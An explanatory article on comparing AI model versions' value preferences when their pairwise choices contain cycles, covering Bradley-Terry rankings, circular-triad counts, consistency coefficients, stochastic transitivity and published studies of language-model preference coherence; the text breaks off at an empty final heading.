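# Comparing the values of AI model versions when their pairwise preferences contain cycles

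## Pairwise value choices and what a cycle does to a ranking

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often have to give up some of one value to serve another. For example, sparing someone's feelings may mean leaving something out. Developers release new versions every few months, and both they and outside researchers want to know whether the models' priorities have changed. They usually make each version choose between values two at a time, turn the choices into a ranking, and compare the rankings. This works only if the choices fit a ranking. A model can pick honesty over kindness, kindness over fairness, and fairness over honesty, in which case none of the three can be ranked above the other two.

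### Forced choice

A forced-choice question offers two options and no way to decline. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) described two states of the world to a model, labeled them A and B, and told it to reply with only the letter of the one it preferred. The 500 options were outcomes such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. The same format works with the names of values. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drew 16 values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI and asked, for instance, which of two values is more important to uphold. It asked about every pair in both orders and in five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions.

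A single answer is weak evidence of a model's preference because a language model normally draws its answer at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get a different answer the next time. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked most questions ten times, at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random the draw is; at zero, the model gives its most likely answer every time, so repeating the question adds nothing. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026, it asked each question in one set 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and counted how often an answer differed from the model's majority answer. The rate for Mythos Preview was 8%, so the favored option won about 92% of the time on average. The rate was below 24% for every other model in the comparison.

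Presenting each pair of options in both orders and averaging the results helps keep a model's habit of choosing a particular letter from being mistaken for a preference between values. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed as A. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as indifference, which the model could not express directly because the format didn't allow ties. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and it made their fitted scores markedly better at predicting held-out choices, which is some evidence for this interpretation. The interpretation may not hold in every case, but averaging is useful even where it doesn't.

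The *win probability* is how often a model picks one value over another when researchers repeat the same choice, giving equal weight to both orders in which the values can appear.

That number depends on the question as well as on the model. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, gave 24 models two extra answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". On abstract questions about values, the models chose one of those two between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Forced choice can therefore produce a winner for a pair where the model would otherwise have chosen neither value. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' priorities on an abstract questionnaire with their priorities in concrete conflicts. The priorities shifted, and for the average value, about eight of the ten models moved in the same direction.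 Any comparison of two versions has to keep the questions, the wording and the permitted answers the same, or changes in the test will affect the result.

### From choices to one ranking

With 16 values there are 120 win probabilities, so most projects compress them into one score per value, which can be an average. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of four broad values in dilemmas from Reddit forums, computed how often each value won against each of the other three and combined those rates into an overall preference score.

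The more common tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each value i a single score sᵢ and makes the win probability a logistic function of the score difference:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 about 0.88. To fit the model, one looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Many projects then convert the result to Elo, the rating scale familiar from chess. The formula, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) states it, is 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × score. A lead of 400 points then amounts to odds of ten to one. Only differences carry meaning, and the 1500 is a convention. (Mazeika and colleagues used a relative of this model, the Thurstonian model, which gives each option a bell curve of possible scores instead of a single number.)

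One public example, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026), is a website that ranks people, companies, countries, sports and Pokémon by how strongly leading models favor them. The rankings of people use four questions, including whose growing influence the model would welcome more and whom it trusts more to do the right thing. The site presents every pair to each model in both orders, drops refusals, fits a Bradley-Terry model to the win counts and reports Elo scores. Each model gets each question about a pair only once per order, so the win probability for any one pair under one question can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The finer gradations in the ranking come from pooling thousands of pairs. The dashboard also publishes the outcome of every pair, so anyone can check whether the choices behind a given ranking contain cycles.

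Larger rankings often rest on too few pairs to check for cycles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the test report released with the models, gives Elo ratings for 3,640 tasks, fitted to 50 rounds of pairwise choices. If each task appears once per round, those rounds cover about 91,000 of some 6.6 million possible pairs. In an interim write-up on the Alignment Forum, a researcher named Tim fitted Bradley-Terry rankings of 3,302 values to 43,960 chat questions, fewer than one for every hundred pairs. A cycle among three items can be detected only if the data include all three pairs, which will seldom be the case in data this sparse.

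The standard way to compare the rankings of two models or versions is a rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho, which equals 1 when the orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Chiu and colleagues used it to compare the values models state with the choices they make in dilemmas, and found −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the same system card, Anthropic makes a similar comparison of how its own models prioritize possible changes to their circumstances, such as being able to end conversations. It reports "rank agreements" for Mythos 5.1 of 0.93 with Claude Mythos 5 and 0.92 with Claude Opus 5, and of 0.48 to 0.82 with three other models. The design compares each change with outside alternatives, such as being more helpful to a user, but not with the other changes, so it could not reveal a cycle among them.

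Mahajan and colleagues show that such a correlation can change greatly without any change in a model's values. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between stated and revealed rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the questions about stated values allowed neutral answers. When the dilemmas allowed them too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The researchers concluded that a rank correlation is an unreliable summary of a model's behavior when the model has no clean total ordering. The problem they found came from missing preferences, but cycles cause a related problem even when the model has a clear preference on every pair.

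### Margins, tournaments and circular triads

The *margin* of one value over another is twice the first value's win probability, minus one. It is +1 if the model always chooses the first value, 0 for an even split, and −1 if the model never chooses the first value. Reversing the pair flips the sign, so if honesty has a margin of +0.40 over kindness, kindness has a margin of −0.40 over honesty.

Preferences are *transitive* when preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. Whether a model's majority preferences are transitive depends only on which value wins each pair, so we can ignore the sizes of the majorities for this question. The *tournament* is the record of which value wins the majority of choices in each pair, with no distinction between a majority of 0.51 and one of 0.99.

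Three values that beat one another in a circle form a *circular triad*, the smallest possible cycle. If every pair has a winner, these are the only cycles we need to look for, because any longer cycle implies a triad among its values. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a triad; if A beats C, then A, C and D do. The same argument reduces any longer cycle to a triad, so a tournament without circular triads is transitive and its values can be ranked in exactly one order.

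Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce a circular triad, because honesty, for example, would need a higher score than kindness, kindness a higher score than fairness, and fairness a higher score than honesty. Tim notes that the assumption of transitivity may fail for the values of language models. Tim's fits predicted held-out choices with 88.1% accuracy for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, where guessing gives 50%. Cycles, near-even choices, and choices that change with the context could all contribute to the low figure, and accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these causes. Studies find circular triads at widely varying rates; *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) found intransitive patterns in nearly all the models it tested.

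### Three versions of an imaginary model

A small example illustrates the difficulty, using three versions of one model and four values: honesty (H), kindness (K), fairness (F) and tradition (T). The win probabilities are invented and assumed to have no sampling error.

| Pair | Version 1: win probability | Version 1: margin | Version 2: win probability | Version 2: margin | Version 3: win probability | Version 3: margin |
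|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H over K | 0.70 | +0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.675 | +0.35 |
| K over F | 0.70 | +0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.675 | +0.35 |
| F over H | 0.55 | +0.10 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| H over T | 0.95 | +0.90 | 0.95 | +0.90 | 0.725 | +0.45 |
| K over T | 0.90 | +0.80 | 0.90 | +0.80 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| F over T | 0.85 | +0.70 | 0.85 | +0.70 | 0.675 | +0.35 |

Tradition loses to every other value in all three versions, so it ranks last. The other three values form a cycle. In Version 1, honesty beats kindness, kindness beats fairness, and fairness narrowly beats honesty. Version 3 has the same cycle with different margins, and its majorities against tradition are much smaller. In Version 2, the cycle is reversed, so kindness beats honesty, fairness beats kindness, and honesty beats fairness.

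A rank correlation between Version 1 and Version 2 requires a rank for each value, but the choices determine only tradition's rank. Ranking the other three values means overruling one of the three majorities in the cycle. Depending on which one is overruled, Version 1's ranking becomes H-K-F-T, K-F-H-T or F-H-K-T, and Version 2's becomes H-F-K-T, F-K-H-T or K-H-F-T. For four items, Spearman's rho is 1 − D/10, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Of the nine ways to pair a Version 1 ranking with a Version 2 ranking, six give a correlation of 0.8 and three give 0.2. Any two different Version 1 rankings correlate at only 0.4, so on this measure they can be less similar to each other than to a Version 2 ranking.

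One could break each cycle by ignoring its weakest majority, which is roughly the idea behind Kemeny orderings, the orderings that contradict the choices as little as possible. Or one could give honesty, kindness and fairness the same rank. The ranks are then the same in both versions and their correlation is exactly 1, although every majority among the three values has reversed.

A Bradley-Terry model always returns scores, and so nearly always a ranking, even when the preferences contain a cycle. But when every pair gets the same number of questions, the fit depends only on each value's total wins. In Version 1, the win probabilities add up to 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.95 = 2.10 for honesty, 1.90 for kindness, 1.70 for fairness and 0.30 for tradition. In Version 2, honesty's total is 0.40 + 0.75 + 0.95 = 2.10 again, and the other three totals also match, so the two versions receive identical scores.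 The fitted model puts the probability that fairness beats honesty at about 0.38 for both, while the actual figures are 0.55 in Version 1 and 0.25 in Version 2. Version 3 has different totals (1.80, 1.70, 1.60 and 0.90), but they fall in the same order. All three versions therefore rank the values honesty, kindness, fairness, tradition, and every rank correlation between them is 1.

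## Counting cycles and ruling out sampling noise

The Bradley-Terry fit gave all three versions of the imaginary model the same ranking and did not show that each version's preferences contain a cycle. To find cycles, one has to go back to the tournament. This takes a minute by hand with four values, but 16 values form 560 triads. Counting circular triads is also not enough, because a limited sample of answers can contain some by chance even if the model's underlying preferences have no cycles.

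### The number of circular triads

In a triad that isn't circular, exactly one value beats both of the others. If value i wins wᵢ majorities in all, it does this in C(wᵢ, 2) = wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of values it beats. Adding these up over all n values counts every non-circular triad once, and the remaining triads are circular:

T = C(n, 3) − Σ C(wᵢ, 2)

T is the number of cyclic triads (not tradition), and C(n, 3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the total number of triads. In Version 1, honesty, kindness and fairness win two majorities each and tradition wins none, so T = 4 − (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1.

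With more than three values, the triads can't all be circular at once. The largest possible number is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. In 1940 the statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith used this maximum to define the *coefficient of consistency*:

ζ = 1 − T / (largest possible T)

The coefficient is 1 for a transitive tournament and 0 for one with as many circular triads as possible. Four values allow at most two circular triads, and Version 1 has one, so it scores 0.5. Versions 2 and 3 also score 0.5, because their values win the same numbers of majorities. The coefficient does not depend on the direction of a cycle, so it does not show the main difference between Versions 1 and 2.

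The formula assumes that every pair has a winner. Asking each question equally often in both orders makes the number of answers even, so exact ties can occur, and they are common when two values are close. Ties also create new kinds of inconsistency, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. According to *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017), allowing ties raises the maximum number of inconsistent triads for four items from two to four, so the usual coefficient would have the wrong scale. A simple fix is to break every tie with a coin flip, count the cycles, and average the counts over many repetitions.

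### What coin flips would produce

Coin flips give an average coefficient of 0.5 for four values, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that a model is halfway between consistent and random. The three pairs in a triad have eight possible combinations of winners, all equally likely if each winner is random, and two of the eight are circular (one in each direction). Random choices therefore make a quarter of all triads circular on average. With four values, that is one triad out of four, as in Version 1. With 16 values, it is 140 out of 560, where the maximum is 168, so the average coefficient for coin flips is about 0.17. A report that "10% of triads were circular" should be compared with the 25% expected by chance, not with 100%.

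*Elimination-by-Aspects Models* (Wickelmaier, 2025), the manual for an R package, reprints an example from Kendall and Babington Smith in which one dog chose among six foods, offered two at a time. Meat and chocolate won four choices each, biscuit, pear and cheese two each, and apple one. This makes five circular triads out of 20, exactly the average for coin flips, and a coefficient of 0.375. But four of the five triads include the same choice, apple over meat, although meat beat every other food and apple lost to every other food. If the dog had chosen meat over apple, there would have been one circular triad and a coefficient of 0.875. When each pair gets only one answer, a single odd answer can produce most of the circular triads.

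With only a few values, finding no cycles is weak evidence against random choice. Iida (2009), in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, gives the largest number of circular triads that still lets one reject coin flipping at the 5% level. No such number exists for three, four or five items, because coin flips produce no circular triads 75% of the time with three items, 37.5% with four and about 12% with five. With six items the limit is one triad, and with nine it is 13 out of a possible 30.

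Language models mostly pass this test, but passing shows only that their choices have some structure. A model with 60 circular triads among 16 values has far fewer than coin flips would produce, but 60 might still be far more than a model with a single ordering would produce. So comparing a model with coin flips is the wrong way to decide whether its cycles are real.

### How one true ordering produces cycles

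Suppose a model ranks honesty above kindness and kindness above fairness, and its answers pick the right winner of each pair with the same probability p. The three answers form a circular triad in two cases. In the first, the two neighboring pairs come out right and the outer pair (honesty against fairness) comes out wrong, with probability p × p × (1 − p). In the second, both neighboring pairs come out wrong and the outer pair comes out right, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p. The sum is p(1 − p). *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) gives the same rate for this model at any number of items. At p = 0.9, 9% of triads are circular. Among 16 values, that would be about 50 circular triads, even though the model's values have a consistent ordering.

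Repeating each question reduces accidental cycles because the majority answer is more likely to be right than a single one, but the improvement is slow when values are close. If the better value has a win probability of 0.55 in every pair, ten answers per pair with random tie-breaking still leave about 24% of triads circular, hardly fewer than coin flips would. A hundred answers per pair reduce this to about 13%, and accidental cycles become rare only at roughly a thousand. Mazeika and colleagues used ten answers per pair for most questions, which is plenty when the win probability is 0.9 but very few when it is 0.55.

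Kendall and Babington Smith saw that circular triads can have more than one cause. In Iida's summary, the items may differ by less than the judge can distinguish, the property being judged may not fit on a single scale, or several such effects may operate together. The first cause is compatible with a true ordering, and the second is the one of interest for a language model's values.

### Simulating a model with a single ordering

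To separate the two, one can work out how many circular triads a model with a single ordering would have shown in the same test:

1. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to the real answers to get a win probability for every pair.
2. For each pair, draw as many simulated answers from that probability as the real test contained.
3. Find the majority winners, treat ties exactly as in the real data, and count the circular triads.
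4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and note how often the simulated count is at least as high as the real one.

If this happens in fewer than 5% of the simulations, a single set of scores is a poor explanation for the observed cycles. Singh and Davidov (2026) set the threshold for a triad count this way in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, using 100,000 simulated data sets. The R package described in Wickelmaier's manual can fit the model and simulate from it, but the p-value from its built-in test for circular triads comes from comparing the count with coin-flip choices, not with choices simulated from the fitted model.

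Version 1 is small enough to do without a computer simulation. Suppose its win probabilities came from 20 answers per pair, so that fairness beat honesty 11 times to 9. The Bradley-Terry fit gives honesty a 0.56 chance against kindness, kindness 0.56 against fairness, and honesty 0.62 against fairness. Over 20 answers, the favored value then wins the majority with probability of about 0.70, 0.70 and 0.86. Tradition almost never wins a majority, so only one triad matters. Its chance of being circular is

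0.70 × 0.70 × 0.14 + 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.86 ≈ 0.15

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) adds up the same expression over all triads to get the expected count for longer lists. A 15% chance is too high to rule out sampling noise. With 100 answers per pair and the same proportions, the chance falls to about 2%, although the count and the coefficient are unchanged.

The simulation treats every answer as an independent draw, so repeats at a temperature of zero have to count as a single answer. Repeats of the same wording aren't fully independent either, because a wording that favors honesty will favor it every time. If the real answers are less independent than the simulated ones, the real count will vary more than the simulated count, and some cycles will look more convincing than they are.

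A low count of cyclic triads is weaker evidence against real cycles than a high count is for them. Singh and Davidov simulated data sets with two overlapping cycles among 30 items and ten comparisons per pair. The triad count detected the cycles in 7.8% of the data sets, hardly more than its false alarm rate, while a test on the cyclic part of the preferences detected them in 81.8%. Their comparisons produced graded scores, which puts a method that uses only winners at a particular disadvantage, but the weakness is general because a few real cycles can easily be lost among hundreds of triads.

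Chatterjee and Bhattacharya instead construct confidence intervals for the coefficient. Their method needs many items and treats them as a random sample from a large population. A list of 16 values that researchers picked by hand meets neither condition, so the simulation is more suitable here.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Rejecting the simulation doesn't by itself establish a cycle, because preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model and still have a clear order. Under the model, the odds multiply, so if honesty beats kindness with probability 0.70 and kindness beats fairness with probability 0.80, honesty must beat fairness with probability 0.90. A clear order only requires that last probability to be above 0.50.

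R Documentation's *Stochastic Transitivity* gives three less demanding conditions. Write P(A, B) for the probability that A wins against B. Each condition applies whenever P(A, B) ≥ 0.5 and P(B, C) ≥ 0.5:

- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: P(A, C) ≥ 0.5.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity*: P(A, C) ≥ the smaller of P(A, B) and P(B, C).
- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: P(A, C) ≥ the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C).

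Keeping the first two probabilities at 0.70 and 0.80, everything depends on how honesty does against fairness:

| Honesty over fairness | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | holds | holds | holds | fits |
| 0.85 | holds | holds | holds | doesn't fit |
| 0.75 | holds | holds | fails | doesn't fit |
| 0.60 | holds | fails | fails | doesn't fit |
| 0.45 | fails | fails | fails | doesn't fit |

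Fairness beats honesty only in the last row, so only a failure of the weak form is a majority cycle. In the rows for 0.75 and 0.60, honesty does worse against fairness than kindness does, which is odd because honesty beats kindness. But every majority in those rows still supports the order honesty, kindness, fairness. A study that reports "transitivity violations" without saying which form was violated may have found no cycles.

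Preferences can violate strong transitivity well before they form a majority cycle. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, take three items with equal gaps between neighbors and add a cyclic component of the same size to all three pairs. Strong transitivity fails once that component exceeds half the gap, but a majority cycle appears only once it exceeds twice the gap. Between those thresholds, the preferences have a substantial cyclic component that counting circular triads will not detect, however many answers one collects.

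So from the 2% for Version 1, with 100 answers per pair, we can conclude that one score per value doesn't describe the choices. It is less clear whether fairness truly beats honesty, since it won only 55 times out of 100. If the true probability of choosing fairness over honesty were 0.49, with the other pairs as observed, weak transitivity would hold and the ordering would be honesty, kindness, fairness. The test would still show a cycle about 42% of the time.

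Establishing a particular majority cycle requires convincing evidence for each of its three majorities, so the number of answers needed depends on the narrowest one. If the true split between two values were even, a given value would still win 55 or more of 100 answers about 18% of the time. At the same proportion of wins, it would take roughly 300 answers to bring that chance below 5%. In Version 2, the narrowest majorities in the cycle are 0.60. An even split would produce 60 or more wins out of 100 only about 3% of the time, so 100 answers per pair are enough. For a list of 16 values, the threshold should be stricter, because some of the 560 triads will pass a 5% test by luck.

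### Missing pairs and lists of different length

Asking about every pair many times gets expensive, so researchers often ask about only some pairs. The formula for T then doesn't apply, because it requires complete results for every value. Pokharel and colleagues instead use the complete triads, those whose three pairs were all tested. If each pair is included independently with probability q, a triad is complete with probability q³, and the proportion of complete triads that are circular is an unbiased estimate of the *triad rate*, the proportion of all triads that are circular. Multiplying this estimate by C(n, 3) gives an estimate of T, which can be used to estimate the coefficient. In their simulations with 30 items, the estimated coefficient stayed centered on the true value of 0.859 even when only 20% of pairs were present, though it varied more between samples.

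If pairs are chosen at random, the share of triads that are complete is about the cube of the share of pairs compared. Comparing 40% of the pairs among 16 values therefore leaves about 36 complete triads out of 560. A longer list can yield many more complete triads from a smaller share of pairs. Anthropic's rating of 3,640 tasks covered at most 1.4% of the pairs, but if the rounds paired tasks at random, the data would include around 21,000 complete triads. That is enough to estimate the overall rate of circular triads, although most individual triads would be incomplete, and with one answer per pair much of the rate would be noise. The estimate also requires that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the answers, because a design that saves effort by concentrating on close contests will oversample the triads most likely to come out circular.

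Results from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable, and the coefficient is especially misleading. If a list contains only the cycle of honesty, kindness and fairness, the coefficient is 0, because that cycle is the only triad. Adding tradition, which loses to all three, raises the coefficient to 0.5, and adding a fifth value that loses to all the others raises it to 0.8, even though the cycle has not changed. This is partly because the coefficient's scale depends on the number of values. A triad rate of 10% corresponds to a coefficient of 0.72 with eight values, 0.67 with 16 and close to 0.60 with very many.

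Reporting the triad rate solves the scale problem, but the rate still depends on which values are in the list. Near-synonyms raise it because close contests produce cycles by chance, and values that nearly always lose lower it because they are rarely part of a cycle. Pokharel and colleagues show that in a Bradley-Terry model with equal gaps between neighbors, the expected rate falls roughly with the square of the list's length, because most triads in a long list contain values that are far apart. The rate didn't fall this way when they had three small language models rank households for housing aid and patients for emergency care, which they interpret as evidence that the models' errors don't follow the Bradley-Terry pattern. But they varied the length by drawing random subsets from a fixed list. A random subset has, on average, the same triad rate as the full list no matter how the choices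 arose, so the flat rate is not evidence against the Bradley-Terry pattern.

The safest way to compare two versions of a model is to use only the values included in both tests and the same number of answers per pair. A version with fewer answers per pair will tend to show more cycles, even if both versions have the same preferences.

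## How often language models show cycles

Published rates of inconsistent choices range from zero to more than 40%, and much of the spread arises because researchers count different things. In two large studies, models chose between outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty or a gift of money, and these choices reveal something about a model's values. In several others, models judged quality or urgency, such as which of two essays is better.

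### Cycles among 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on their 500 outcomes. They drew random triads from the collected preferences and computed the probability that a triad was circular. This probability fell steeply as models' scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and was below 1% for the largest models. They conclude that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable.

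Coin flips would make 25% of triads circular, so a rate below 1% suggests that cycles are uncommon in these models' choices between such outcomes. The number of cycles could still be large, because the 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triads, and 1% of those would be about 207,000.

The rate is also low because the list includes outcomes as far apart as an asteroid striking the Earth, receiving $10 and receiving $500,000. Values such as honesty, kindness and fairness are probably much closer together, so a model with a rate below 1% on these outcomes could have a far higher rate on a list of values.

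More capable models may show fewer cycles partly because their answers are less noisy. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models also made more decisive choices, which produce fewer accidental cycles. If a model has a single true ordering, raising each majority's chance of being right from 0.9 to 0.99 would cut the expected cycle rate from 9% to about 1%. Mazeika and colleagues do not report how many cycles a model with a single ordering would have shown in the same test, so we can't tell from the trend whether weaker models had more real cycles or just noisier answers.

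The choice of pairs adds some uncertainty to the exact figure. To avoid asking about all 124,750 pairs, the researchers began with a random selection in which every outcome appeared equally often. They fitted scores to the answers, then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had close scores and had appeared in few comparisons. If the triads came from the pairs chosen this way, pairs with close scores were overrepresented, and the rate among all triads would be even lower. But the method also has an optional last step that fills in some of the missing pairs with the fitted model's confident predictions. Three such predictions can never form a cycle, so including them would artificially lower the rate. Mazeika and colleagues do not report whether the triads included predicted pairs, how many triads they drew, or how they counted ties.

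### Ladders of graded options

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) at the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) Lab used the same outcomes to build a different test. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They selected outcomes with a property that could vary by degree, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. For "A human is happy for ten minutes", the versions range from a faint flicker of contentment to happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

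GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders, and the researchers kept 100. For a ladder to be kept, GPT-5.5 had to put its seven steps in the intended order and almost always pick the better of any two steps. GPT-5.5 also checked whether each step changed only the intended property. Only 9 ladders clearly passed this check, while 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept inconclusive ladders that passed the other checks, so some steps may differ in more than the intended property.

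Each model then chose between each step and each of 30 fixed alternatives. It answered each question 20 times at a temperature of zero, ten times with the options in each order. Each combination of a ladder and an alternative gives a curve of seven win probabilities, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next.

When two steps of the same ladder competed directly, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But on average only 59.5% of the curves passed, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1% over 16 configurations (some models appear twice, with and without reasoning). Reasoning here means that the model works through the question in writing before it answers. For the six models tested both ways, the shares of curves that passed were:

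| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, and the GPT-5.4 models most. Model size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, scored 60.0% and 58.2% without reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, may itself make preferences more coherent, but they did not test this.

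The lowest score, 10.1%, belongs to GLM-4.5 Base, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a web summary of the study, presents this as strong support for the view that a base model contains many possible characters and later training selects among them. If so, the base model's answers might be a mixture of orderings. The evidence is weaker than the summary suggests, because the study includes only one base model and measured it differently. The researchers read the base model's probabilities directly but collected repeated answers from the other models. A curve fails if it falls even slightly at any step, and exact probabilities can differ slightly at every step. Repeated answers at a temperature of zero often give equal results for neighboring steps, which pass. Still, 87.4% of the base model's curves had a statistically significant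 upward trend, compared with an average of 77.2% for all configurations.

Ajayi and colleagues also found fewer passing curves for religion and personal freedom than for life and species. They suggested that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. But the final set has only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, too few to support a conclusion about whole subjects.

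### When a falling curve is a cycle

MINT Lab describes a falling curve as a preference cycle, but a curve can also fall without one. The description is correct if a model prefers step 4 to the alternative, the alternative to step 5, and step 5 to step 4, because those three choices form a circular triad.

Ajayi and colleagues give an example of a failing curve in which the win probability is 0.50 at step 4 and 0.48 at step 5. Step 4 only ties with the alternative, so there is no majority cycle. A curve that falls from 0.90 to 0.85 also fails, although both steps clearly beat the alternative. With 20 answers, a difference of one answer is enough to produce that fall.

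If a model always picks step 5 over step 4 when the two are compared directly, any fall in the curve between them violates moderate stochastic transitivity, but only a fall from above 0.5 to below it creates a majority cycle. The 40.5% of curves that failed are therefore an upper limit on the share containing such a cycle, and the true share could be much lower. Ajayi and colleagues define a measure that would come close to settling this, the share of curves that clearly cross 0.5 more than once, but they do not report results for it.

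Sampling noise is probably not the main cause of the falls. Repeated answers at a temperature of zero vary so little that most win probabilities should be near 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0.5 means that the model's choice depended on the order of the options. Many of the falls may therefore be large, but a fall from 1 to 0.5 ends in a tie, which is not a majority cycle. Wording could also matter, because each step is worded only one way, and an awkward phrase could make the model less likely to choose a better outcome.

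The test also has a weakness in the other direction, because a completely flat curve passes. If a model always prefers the alternative to all seven steps, its curve stays at zero. That may be sensible when the alternative is much better, but the curve then doesn't show how the model weighs the steps. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of passing curves (80.1%) and the lowest share with a significant upward trend (58.0%). Over all 16 configurations, the correlation between the two shares is about −0.54. A model can therefore have a high pass rate partly because it is insensitive to the differences between steps.

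### Why the two results are compatible

A model could fail a large share of the curves with very few circular triads, because each curve contains 21 triads made up of the alternative and two steps, and one misplaced step can make as few as one of them circular. If every failing curve contained exactly one circular triad, the average failure rate of 40.5% would mean that 1.9% of these triads were circular, and for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning the share would be just under 1%. The real rates could be higher, since a misplaced step can create several circular triads, or lower, since many failing curves may contain none.

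The triads also differ. A triad from the ladder test always contains two versions of the same outcome, often nearly equal in value, while a random triad from 500 outcomes rarely does. The two studies also have almost no models in common, so their results aren't conflicting measurements of the same model.

Both studies can therefore be right. Majority cycles seem to be rare in capable models when the outcomes are far apart, but even strong models often depart from what a single score per option would predict. Someone who compares two versions by counting cycles would miss most of these departures. Neither study asked models to choose between named values such as honesty and fairness, so the rates for such values could be quite different.

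### Judgments of quality and urgency

Researchers have also looked for cycles when models judge, for example, which of two answers to a question is better. These choices are not evidence about the model's values in the same sense, because the researcher supplies the criterion and there may be a correct answer. But close comparisons, ties and order effects can produce cycles in both cases.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models judge answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with several answers each. The 8-billion-parameter model gave intransitive judgments in 10.8% of samples, and the 70-billion-parameter model in 7.6%. Under the paper's definition, judgments are intransitive whenever A beats B and B beats C but A fails to beat C, even if A and C tie, so these percentages are not rates of strict cycles.

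A model with few cycles may still produce a different ranking when tested again. Pokharel and colleagues separate consistency within a run from stability between runs. A judge that picks a new random ordering for each run and follows it perfectly has no cycles, but its rankings change every time. It is also possible for a judge to repeat the same circular answers in every run, which makes its results stable despite many cycles.

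They measured both properties in their housing and emergency-care tests, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each run covered a random 40% of the pairs. To measure stability, they used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Converting their coefficients of consistency into triad rates gives these results for three of the four datasets:

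| Cases | Llama: circular triads | Llama: tau | DeepSeek: circular triads | DeepSeek: tau | Qwen: circular triads | Qwen: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 2.1% | 0.923 | 3.7% | 0.887 | 4.0% | 0.925 |
| Families | 3.4% | 0.880 | 4.6% | 0.885 | 5.2% | 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | 2.5% | 0.895 | 4.0% | 0.896 | 4.5% | 0.897 |

Llama had the fewest circular triads on all four datasets, including single adults (1.8%), while Qwen always had the most stable rankings. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that choosing a model on only one of these measures can be misleading. The clearest example is the families dataset, where Qwen had the most circular triads but put 96.5% of pairs in the same order in both runs, compared with 94% for Llama. For emergency patients, the tau values are too close to rank the models from two runs each.

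Tau also depends on how many pairs a run covers. In Pokharel and colleagues' 30-item simulation, raising the share of pairs compared from 20% to 100% left the average coefficient of consistency unchanged but increased agreement between runs from about 0.55 to 1. More comparisons can therefore stabilize a ranking without removing any of the cycles behind it. Because two runs of the same model can disagree, a difference between two versions' rankings is evidence of change only if it is larger than the difference between runs of the same model.

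### Close pairs and ties

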